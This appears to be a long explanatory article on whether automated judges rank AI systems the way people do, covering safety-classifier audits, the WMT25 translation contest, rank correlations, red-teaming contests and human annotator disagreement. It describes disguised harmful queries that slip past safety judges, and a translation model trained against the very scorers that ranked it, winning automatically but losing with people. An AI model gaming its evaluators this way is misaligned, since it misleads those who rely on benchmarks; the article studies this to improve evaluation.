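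On the disguised queries, YuFeng-XGuard had the highest recall, at 64%, with a precision of 56%. WildGuard had the highest precision, at 65%, but its recall was only 23%. PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69% of the safe answers. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy in the audit, at 83.6%, but about 80% of the answers were safe, so a judge that labeled every answer safe would have scored within four points of it.

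The judges did worst on the two disguises that produced the most unsafe answers, both of which spread the harmful meaning across separate lines of text. One drew unsafe answers 91% of the time, the highest rate of all 21 disguises, but the seven judges caught only 1% to 26% of them. Even the judge that caught the most would have correctly flagged unsafe answers on only about 24% of all queries. Another disguise, which split the query into fragments, produced unsafe answers 57% of the time. A judge that caught just half of those would rank it above the more effective disguise, unless false positives made up the difference.

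### A check with 93% agreement

Not every audit finds such poor performance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared several ways of training models to refuse harmful requests, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge rated an average of 9.9% of responses harmful under the paper's new method, compared with 23.5% under standard training.

One audit of GPT-4o-mini as a safety judge sampled 100 responses that it had flagged and 100 that it had not, spread across three models, three benchmarks and three stages or methods of training. Two of the study's researchers labelled the responses without knowing the model, the training method or the judge's verdict. The judge's verdicts matched the final human labels on 93% of the responses. Of its 14 mistakes, 13 were harmful responses that it had labelled safe.

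Kumar and colleagues argue that these one-sided errors make their comparison conservative, because missing the same share of harmful responses for every training method shrinks the measured gap between methods. For example, if a judge catches 88% of harmful responses and produces almost no false positives, a real gap of 15.5 points would appear as roughly 13.6.

That conclusion depends on the miss rate being similar for each method, which 14 errors pooled across all of them can't establish. The sample could also support a different assumption, that 13% of the responses the judge called safe were harmful under both training methods. The real gap would then be about 11.7 points, slightly smaller than the measured one. The human-judged rates would be about 33% for standard training and 21% for the new method, more than double the 9.9% reported for the new method. Under either assumption, the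 new method still ranks as safer.

The result is consistent with the less favourable audits because the judge had called half of the sampled responses safe, and none came from an attack that keeps trying until the judge flags something. The gap between the two methods was also large, so it would take more error to change their ranking than if they had been close.

The same check suggests that more capable judges do not necessarily agree more often with human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest agreement, at 82% of the responses, although it is a larger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 91%. Llama Guard 2 agreed on 84.5%. With 200 responses, the two-point difference between GPT-4o-mini and Haiku could easily be chance, but Sonnet's nine-point gap from Haiku is too large to dismiss as chance. Sonnet might have applied a different standard of harm rather than misread the responses.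 RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and the behaviour of AI agents, and found none that was reliable in every setting. Changes as small as reformatting or paraphrasing an answer could cause errors.

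## Competitions and benchmarks ranked by both machines and people

A judge can mislabel many outputs and still put systems in the right order, so the most direct evidence about rankings comes from contests that rank the same entrants once by machine and once by people. The clearest reversal comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, rather than from a safety contest.

### The translation contest of 2025

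*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Entrants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. People judged translations for 16 language pairs, such as English to Czech.

For most language pairs, the automated ranking combined five scorers. GPT-4.1 and Command A served as judges, reading the source text and the translation. The other three, XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, were smaller models trained to predict human ratings. The organisers put all five scores on a common scale and averaged them equally. They did not trust these scorers for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so for those languages they measured how many character sequences a translation shared with a human one.

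The same ranking decided which systems people would judge. The organisers took the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems, which had to be small and openly available, then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18 per language pair. Every other system kept its automated rank as its official result.

For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For the other two, professional translators listed the errors and a formula turned the list into a penalty.

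Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automated ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. People preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. They gave Gemini a higher average score than Shy in 13 of the 15 pairs where the automated ranking had put Shy first.

The size of the reversal varied widely. The ranks below include the human translation as an entrant where there was one. A range of ranks means that a statistical test could not distinguish the systems.

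| From English to | Shy's automated rank | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Gemini's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy was a good system for its size. Human judges ranked it first among the constrained systems in ten language pairs, and in Korean they put it in the top group with Gemini and the human translation. The automated ranking was wrong about how Shy compared with much larger models, and badly wrong about a few languages.

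Tencent publicised the automated result in its *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) as first place in 30 of 31 language pairs. That count includes 15 pairs that people never judged. The report came out in September, two months before the conference where the organisers presented the human results.

### How the automated winner was trained

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the training openly. After ordinary training on translations, they used reinforcement learning with this reward:

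reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The language model DeepSeek-V3 served as a judge. The team then had its translation model write five translations of each text and used the same reward to train a second model to choose among them or combine them.

Two of the three parts of this reward closely resembled scorers used in the automated ranking. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the team trained against a larger version of the same XCOMET scorer, and gave DeepSeek the same judging method that the organisers used with GPT-4.1 and Command A. They say the reversal "may be due to" this training, and that other systems also ranked lower when people judged them. At least some of those systems had used automated scorers in training or to select outputs.

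Before any human results came in, the organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automated ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking, which produce several translations and keep the one that a scorer rates highest. They hoped that combining several scorers would limit the problem, but noted that trained scorers tend to agree with one another, so a system that scores well with one will often score well with the rest. They also noted that some entrants had trained their systems directly to do well under the judging method included as a safeguard.

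The individual scores for English to Czech fit this account:

| Scorer | Shy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | Shy |
| MetricX | −5.5 | −6.2 | Shy |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | Shy |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | Gemini |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | Gemini |
| People | 87.1 | 88.7 | Gemini |

All three trained scorers ranked Shy above Gemini, including two that the team does not list as part of its reward. Both judges preferred Gemini, as people did, though Command A's margin was only a tenth of a point. Shy came first on average because its large lead on the trained scorers outweighed its small deficit with the judges.

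This is weaker evidence than a training experiment with a control run. Nobody has trained a version of Shy without the XCOMET and DeepSeek rewards, so we can't tell how much of its lead in automated scoring those rewards caused. The trained scorers might also have undervalued Gemini's style for reasons unrelated to Shy.

The Egyptian Arabic results show that automated scoring can go wrong even without tuning. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian dialect that the task asked for. Annotators scored such translations near zero, but scorers that aren't given the target language can't penalise the wrong one. The GPT-4.1 judge was given it, and its five highest-rated systems were the same five that people rated highest. Averaging its scores with those of the other four scorers diluted the effect of that information, and Shy came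 first. Even the GPT-4.1 judge gave Shy 75 out of 100, while people gave it 3.2.

Zheng and colleagues report only automated results for their finished system, Shy, although their introduction mentions human assessment. They write that Shy ranked first in all 31 language pairs, but their table shows a rank of 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The table also lists Shy's Bhojpuri score as 40.6. In the organisers' list, that score belongs to Gemini, and Shy's is 28.8. Human raters gave Shy's Bhojpuri translations 1.7 out of 100.

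### What a rank correlation can hide

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two rankings with a rank correlation. Kendall's tau, one of the most common, looks at every possible pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's tau equals 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's rho, the main alternative, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of positions.

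Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho both give little weight to a mistake about first place. If a scorer swaps the top two of ten systems and ranks the rest correctly, 44 of the 45 pairs agree and one does not, so tau is 43/45, or 0.96. Rho is 0.99, yet a buyer who picks the scorer's top system would get the second-best one.

Weak entrants are easy to rank, so including them can hide disagreement about the best systems. Suppose that a scorer reverses the human order of the best five of 20 systems but otherwise matches the human ranking. The two rankings disagree on only ten of the 190 pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0.89. If the leaderboard included only the best five, tau would be −1.

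The WMT25 results include a real example. The figures below come from the published scores of the 18 machine systems that people judged in each language pair. They exclude the human translation.

| From English to | Kendall's tau | Range of human scores | Human place of the automated winner | Points behind the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.82 | 10.5–77.6 | 4th | 14.4 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 70.5–88.4 | 2nd | 0.2 |
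| Egyptian Arabic | −0.20 | 0.9–77.0 | joint 12th | 73.8 |

The automated ranking correlated far better with the human ranking in Icelandic than in Chinese. But it was more useful for choosing a translation system in Chinese, where its top-ranked system was almost as good as the best one. In Icelandic, its top-ranked system was more than 14 points worse than the best.

In Icelandic, removing Shy, the tuned system, from the comparison raises tau only from 0.82 to 0.85, but it changes the automated winner to Gemini, which people also ranked first. Because one tuned system can change first place, the most important position on the leaderboard, with so little effect on tau, a correlation measured on systems built without the scorer is a poor guide to what will happen once somebody tunes to it.

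The Chinese result has a different explanation. People's scores for all 18 systems fell within a range of 18 points, compared with 67 in Icelandic, so small scoring errors were enough to reorder many closely ranked systems. Those errors lowered the correlation but mattered little, because the reordered systems were nearly equal in quality.

A leaderboard can also report where people rank the system that won on automated scoring, and how far they score it below their top choice. Correlation doesn't show either figure, and both require human scores for only the strongest entrants.

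### The contest a year later

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) promised human evaluation of every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and no preliminary machine ranking. The announcement gives no reason for the change. The change removes both ways automated scoring influenced the 2025 outcome: scores no longer determine which systems people evaluate, and developers can't advertise an automated first place in the two months before the human results.

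*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 contest that directly tested what happens when a scorer chooses the output. The goal was to build reference translations for language pairs that had none. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated 3,277 documents under several sets of instructions. Automated scorers rated every version, and a program kept the highest-rated one for each document.

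An early version of the program chose many translations in the wrong language. A language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents, nine of them wrongly. The worst case was Belarusian, where 63 of 198 selected translations were in another language, 50 in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. The scorers had rated fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations.

Kanojia and colleagues added a penalty for translations in the wrong language, which removed all the flagged cases, and entered the revised system in the contest. People rated it level with the strongest systems where it had selected a leading model's translation, but up to 17 points lower elsewhere. More than half of the selected translations came from smaller open models, so the scorer had often rejected a version by GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Correcting the one error the researchers could detect did not make the scorer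 reliable in other respects.

The same researchers checked the three scorers against the 2025 human results in seven language pairs. The average tau for ranking systems was only 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for XCOMET. These figures are much lower than the combined ranking's for Icelandic and Chinese, perhaps because each scorer was used alone and without a human translation for comparison. On the 2026 candidates, however, the three scorers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues attribute that agreement to the easy part of the task, telling usable translations from broken ones. Agreement among automated scorers is therefore poor evidence that they can rank the top systems.

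Newer automated scorers agree better with human rankings. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces results from the 2026 contest for automated scorers. It gives each scorer's soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well the scorer's ordering of each pair of systems matches the human ordering, allowing for statistical uncertainty in both.

| Scorer | Type | Agreement with human system rankings |
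|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Judge | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge | 0.920 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.890 |
| XCOMET | Trained scorer | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi | Trained scorer | 0.724 |

XCOMET did worse than chrF, a simple count of shared character sequences, although it was built to predict human ratings. This may be because entrants tune their systems to trained scorers, and probably few tune to chrF, but the results don't test that explanation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems, while older scorers that use reference translations did better at judging single passages.

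Entrants have already started to use the better judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tests how different scorers rank eight translations of each of about 200 passages from the 2025 contest. The best trained scorer had a rank correlation (tau) with the human order of 0.05 in Chinese and 0.09 in Russian. A judge based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing two translations at a time, reached 0.22 and 0.31. It picked the translation that people liked best 20% of the time in Chinese and 36% in Russian, compared with 12.5% by chance.

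Wu and colleagues then used that judge to choose the translations they entered in the 2026 contest. This was sensible and may well have improved their system. But the judge is an earlier version of the one that agreed best with people at that contest, so an automated ranking built on the newer version could have favoured their entry for the same reason that the 2025 ranking favoured Shy. Dietz predicted this cycle for search systems.

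Tencent's comparison of translation models suggests that the choice of judge can change which model ranks first. *Hy-MT3* ranks models by the average verdict of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. Among models allowed to reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself ranks first. A second scoring method, based on an OpenAI model, ranks it fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The difference could come from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash favouring its own translations, but it could also be chance, because the top four were within 0.6 points of each other under the second method. People did not rank these models on the same tests, so we can't say which order is right.

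### Safety contests

Safety contests have rarely published complete rankings of the same entrants by both automated and human scoring. In the red-teaming track of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, teams competed to draw harmful behaviour out of language models. The organisers used classifiers to choose ten finalists, then ranked those ten by human scores.

In this design, people choose the winner, but only from the teams that reached the final on the classifiers' scores. A team that exploited the classifiers' mistakes could reach the final and then finish low, while a team whose attacks the classifiers failed to recognise would be eliminated, however harmful people would have found the results. WMT25 had the same weakness, since people saw only the systems that the automated ranking had selected.

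The final order of the ten teams does not show whether people reversed the classifiers' ranking, because checking that would require both sets of scores for the same finalists. The challenge is still a useful example of how to divide the work between machines and people.

The organisers of the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS) 2024 changed the scoring formula during the test phase, and one team said it had adapted its method to the scores it observed. A change of formula can also reorder entrants, even if every output stays the same. Suppose one attack scores 90 for harmfulness and 40 for a second quality, while another scores 70 for both. If harmfulness counts for 80% of the total, the first attack wins by 80 to 70. If the two qualities count equally, the second wins by 70 to 65.

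The team's remark shows that entrants follow the scoring formula. It does not show that they overfit to the scorer, because people might also find the resulting attacks more harmful. Checking for overfitting would require people to rate the team's outputs from before and after it adapted.

### Benchmarks where the two orders agreed

Human and automated evaluations agree closely on some safety benchmarks. In UniSAFE, a safety benchmark for models that work with both text and images, the human and automated rankings of the models were identical. PersistBench, which tests how chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, found correlations near −0.9 between human ratings and automated failure rates. A negative correlation indicates agreement here, because a model that fails more often should get lower ratings.

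When a scorer and human judges rank the models identically, they agree on the winner, but the match is weaker evidence when there are few models. A scorer that ranked three models at random would match the human order one time in six, compared with one time in 720 for six models. A correlation of −0.9 is strong evidence that the scorer separates bad models from good ones, but it can still misrank the best models, as happened with the Icelandic translations.

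Both results were also measured at a favourable time. The models in a new benchmark were usually finished before its judge existed, so developers may have trained against similar judges but could not have tuned to this one. The same check could come out differently two years later, after developers have begun tuning their models to the benchmark.

An earlier study, SOS-Bench (2024), tested whether the models preferred by judges that compare answers by overall quality also do better on separate measures of safety, factual knowledge and following instructions. It found no such relationship and concluded that the judges gave more weight to style than to substance.

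This problem differs from the one at WMT25. A judge set up to pick the better answer overall could do that well and still be useless for ranking safety. The comparison also used other automated tests rather than human labels, so it does not establish a rank reversal in the strict sense. It is still a good reason not to treat a high place on a general preference leaderboard as evidence of safety.

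Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and each measurement is valid. A rate based on one try per request measures something different from a rate based on the best of many tries. Two rates also measure different things if one is based on plainly dangerous requests and the other on a set that includes many requests a model could reasonably answer. In such cases, the ranking would mean little even if people confirmed every verdict.

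### Distance and tuning

Two factors explain much of why some of these rankings survived human review and others did not. The first is how far apart the systems are, compared with how much the scorer's error varies between systems. The second is whether anyone used the scorer to help build a system.

A simple model quantifies this. Suppose people rate one of two systems higher, the scorer's error varies between systems with a standard deviation of about two points, and the test is large enough to make sampling error negligible. In the last column, the lower-rated system has gained six extra points by tuning to the scorer's mistakes.

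| Gap in human scores | Chance that the worse system ranks first, no tuning | Chance after the worse system gains six points by tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36% | 96% |
| 5 points | 4% | 64% |
| 10 points | 0.02% | 8% |

Without tuning, ranking mistakes are common only between nearly equal systems, where they do the least harm. The English to Chinese ranking resembles this case. Tuning makes larger mistakes likely at the top of the leaderboard, because the extra points move a system up. Shy's place in the Icelandic ranking looks like an example of this.

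Even a wide gap between systems doesn't make an automated ranking reliable if the scorer can't detect what separates them. Human scores for Egyptian Arabic ranged from almost 0 to 77, a wider range than in Icelandic, yet the automated ranking was worse than useless. Most of that range came from whether a system wrote in the right dialect, which most of the automated scorers did not check. A safety scorer could fail in the same way if it checked whether an answer sounded cooperative while people checked whether it contained dangerous information.

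Rankings of attacks are the most vulnerable to tuning to the judge, because many attacks use a judge's verdicts to choose their outputs. Rankings of models are less vulnerable if developers have not trained against the judge, which outsiders can rarely confirm. The organisers could offer an explanation for the reversal only because Tencent's team had described its reward in a published paper.

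## How far human judgment can serve as the standard

A rank reversal shows that an automated scorer and a group of people disagree about two systems. Blaming the scorer assumes that the people were right, but people who label safety outputs often disagree with one another. Some of their disagreement comes from haste or misreading, which averages out over many labels. The rest comes from different ideas of what counts as harmful, and collecting more labels from the same kind of people will not remove it.

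### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs that two reviewers label the same way, but this looks too good when most outputs are harmless. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 outputs:

| | Reviewer 2: harmful | Reviewer 2: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer 1: harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 outputs. But each reviewer calls 10% of the outputs harmful, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond that level:

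kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The low figure reflects a real problem, because each reviewer confirmed only half of the outputs that the other called harmful. If both had called half of the outputs harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

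In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 responses. That is lower than in the example, yet their kappa was 0.71. Chance agreement works out to about 50%, so the labels were probably split almost evenly between safe and unsafe.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to larger groups and graded scales. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful models' responses were on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.82 for GPT-4o's responses but 0.53 for those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so agreement measured on one model's responses can overstate agreement on another's. Rare harm lowers alpha, as it lowers kappa, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because harm was rare for both models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports attack success rates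 from this round of ratings of under 3% for Claude and 4% to 7% for GPT-4o.

People also agree less on borderline outputs. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten annotators per item were given the relevant safety rule and decided whether the item broke it. Their individual verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but 72.6% of the time on responses written to fall near the rule's boundary. A language model produced these labels, so some mismatches may be its mistakes. Still, two strong models that both refuse plainly dangerous requests will differ mostly on borderline cases, where human labels are least certain.

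### The MLCommons calibration

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight models by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Several language models together judge the responses. To calibrate this combined judge, the team collected human labels for 859 responses that 12 systems gave to 15 harmful requests, using 10 attacks.

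Reviewers give each response two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" is how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is how much it would help someone carry the behaviour out. For most kinds of harm, a response breaks the standard if either score is 2.

Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of the responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Maple and colleagues do not name the coefficient, so these figures are not directly comparable with the kappas above.

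The verdict can be more reliable than its parts because many disagreements about the parts don't change it. If one reviewer scores legitimization 0 and another scores it 1, neither score makes the response a violation. If one reviewer scores the two parts 2 and 1 and another scores them 1 and 2, they disagree on both parts but reach the same verdict. The 0.88 is therefore good evidence that trained reviewers can apply the overall standard consistently. It gives less support to a ranking based on enablement alone, which a reader worried about weapons might want.

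After this trial, a single reviewer labelled the other 819 responses. The resulting set is useful for comparing candidate judges because they are all scored against the same labels. But the trial covered only 40 responses, about four per attack, and it can't show whether the single reviewer stayed consistent over hundreds more. If that reviewer tended to excuse harmful content in fictional stories, the team would be likely to choose a judge with the same tendency, and the judge's measured accuracy would go up.

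In a set of 859 labelled responses, the chosen judge missed 16.4% of those labelled as violations and flagged 37.9% of those labelled as acceptable. Its error rates can't be the same on the benchmark, because it would then have flagged at least 37.9% of responses, even if all of them were harmless. It flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. The most likely explanation is that the labelled responses were much harder to judge than the ones behind the ranking. If so, even perfect labels for those 859 responses would reveal little about the judge's errors in the ranking.

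### How the rubric changes the order

Even reviewers who agree completely can produce different rankings if they receive different instructions. Maple and colleagues had trouble reproducing published attack success rates partly because studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require the response to achieve the harmful aim of the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted attempts, whereas Liu and colleagues counted only usable answers.

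Suppose Model A is a small model that often complies but gets the facts wrong. Model B is more capable and refuses more often, but when it complies, its instructions usually work.

| Out of 100 harmful requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries to comply | 30 | 15 |
| Answer contains usable harmful content | 5 | 12 |

B is safer if attempts count as unsafe, and A is safer if only usable content does. The labels are correct under both standards, so extra reviewers would only make both results more certain. A company choosing a model to deploy today might care more about usable content. A developer testing its refusal training should care about attempts, because a more capable successor to A could produce working instructions where A failed.

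The MLCommons standard combines the two approaches. A response that complies with a harmful request as if it were routine gets the full legitimization score, so for most kinds of harm it can count as a violation even if its instructions are useless. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, instead gives reviewers a separate label for incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions, so that an agent doesn't look safe merely because it is clumsy.

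How refusals are scored can also change the ranking. Ford and colleagues collected 82,256 human ratings of responses from eight models, using a scale that puts refusals in the same lowest harm category as helpful, harmless answers. Claude models ranked safest, which the researchers attribute to those models' high refusal rates. They recommend treating refusal as a separate outcome.

Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 requests and gives five harmful answers, while another refuses 20 and gives eight. The first model is safer over all requests, since it gives harmful answers to 5% of them, compared with 8% for the second. But half of the answers it gives are harmful, compared with a tenth of the second model's.

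### Expert and lay reviewers

The clearest evidence that the choice of reviewers can change a ranking comes from machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated leading entries from the 2020 WMT contest. Professional translators read each document in full and marked every error. The penalty was usually five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

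For Chinese to English, crowd workers produced the original WMT ratings by comparing each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the ranks of some of the ten entries. Two of the ten were human translations, and WMT had not ranked the first human translation.

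| Entry | WMT crowd ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries. Their ranking agreed with the ranking based on marked errors on 18 of the 36 pairs of entries, a Kendall's tau of 0. Without the human translation, the two rankings agreed on 18 of 28 pairs.

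The two middle columns are a better test of expertise because the crowd and the professionals used the same scale, whereas the WMT ratings and the error marking differed in both method and raters. The professionals nearly reproduced the error-marking order, while the crowd did not. Part of the difference could be noise, since the crowd gave one rating per passage and the professionals gave three.

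Most automated scorers in the study agreed with the expert ranking more closely than WMT's human ratings did. A researcher who used the WMT ratings as the standard would have attributed many ranking reversals to scorer errors when, by the experts' standard, the raters were wrong.

Safety reviewers face a similar problem when the rubric requires them to judge whether a response's content is usable. A lay reader can usually tell whether a model tried to explain how to make a toxin, but only a specialist can tell whether the method would work.

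Training reviewers to apply a written policy doesn't settle whose view of harm should count. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images by 637 people, from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, with earlier verdicts from raters trained in a safety policy. The trained raters did not flag many images that the wider group found biased, though they agreed with it more often on violent and sexually explicit ones. The disagreement doesn't show that the trained raters were wrong, because they were applying a policy while the others used their own judgment. The researchers also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

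Differences between demographic groups were real but modest. Black raters gave higher scores than White raters about 57% of the time when their scores differed, or when ties are split evenly. In simulations using the 450 images in the bias category, panels of five Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else tended to pass. That is about 6% of the category, enough to reorder closely ranked models if the disputed images came mostly from one model. The share is probably lower in ordinary output, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had split earlier raters.

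The wording of a question can also change how much groups of raters differ. *Just a strange pic* (2025) compares how harmful raters found images with how harmful they thought others would find them. The average scores of Black and Latinx raters differed by 0.28 points on the first question and 0.03 on the second.

A demographically balanced panel may miss the most important differences among raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined a set of chatbot conversations with 123 raters per item. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.24), but demographics did little to predict the ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups.

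### When experts disagree

Experts can disagree just as much as lay raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four models to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each response. After practising with a detailed rubric for 90 minutes, they rated each response on eight factors.

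The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters. It was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention disorders.

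The lowest figure was for how well a response explained the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 on this factor, and said in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the experts' scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

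The interviews support that conclusion for this factor, but poor agreement on scores does not necessarily mean disagreement about which model is best. The study's measure counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. A reviewer who gives almost everything a 2 lowers every model's average by a similar amount and has little effect on the order. The order is more likely to change if a reviewer's philosophy favours the way one model tends to respond. Always mentioning that it is an AI would raise a model's score much more with the first psychiatrist than with the second. On this factor, the psychiatrists disagreed more about GPT-5's responses than about any other model's, so the choice of psychiatrist could well affect where GPT-5 ranks.

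### Blinded side-by-side review

Testers can't remove differences in values, but they can prevent some biases. A reviewer who knows which company made a model may judge its answers by the company's reputation, and one who sees the automated score may adjust their verdict to match it, which makes the scorer look more accurate than it is. The phone-agent study therefore hid the models' names, the reference labels, the automated scores and the other expert's verdicts from each expert.

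OpenAI used blinded review to test "safe-completion" training, which rewards a model for helping as far as safety policy allows instead of simply refusing. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) drew 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour from ChatGPT traffic. Three to five reviewers saw each prompt with two anonymous answers in random order. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, then chose the more helpful answer and the one that better balanced safety and helpfulness.

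One comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The other used two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many ways.

| Model | Answers rated safe (2 or 3) | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

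Showing both answers to the same reviewer cancels out much of the difference in strictness between reviewers, because a harsh reviewer marks both answers down. In the Chinese-to-English study by Freitag and colleagues, for example, the harshest translator gave about 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. Each translator rated all ten versions of the same documents, so harsh raters did not put any one version at a disadvantage.

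The reviewers never saw OpenAI's safety policy, yet they broadly agreed with an automated grader that applied it. When two different standards produce the same order, the result depends less on the choice of rubric. But although the models' names were hidden, reviewers could easily tell a bare refusal from an answer that offered alternatives, so any general preference for fuller answers would still affect their judgments. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how often the reviewers agreed with one another, a figure that would help in interpreting a safety gap as small as three percentage points.

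### Reference standard or noisy measurement

One view is that human labels should be the reference for automated scorers. "Harmful" on a leaderboard is supposed to mean what informed people would call harmful under the rubric, so a scorer that consistently disagrees with them is measuring something else. People are also harder to exploit than an automated judge, because a developer can't consult a panel millions of times during training. Developers can still exploit human judgment to some extent, as the votes for Meta's Maverick on Chatbot Arena suggest.

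The opposing view is that human labels are also a noisy measurement of something people dispute. Jafari and colleagues argue that even averaging the ratings is a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system will make and who bears the risk. The translation results show that a poorly designed human evaluation can be less reliable than software. But automated labels can conflict too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in one dataset.

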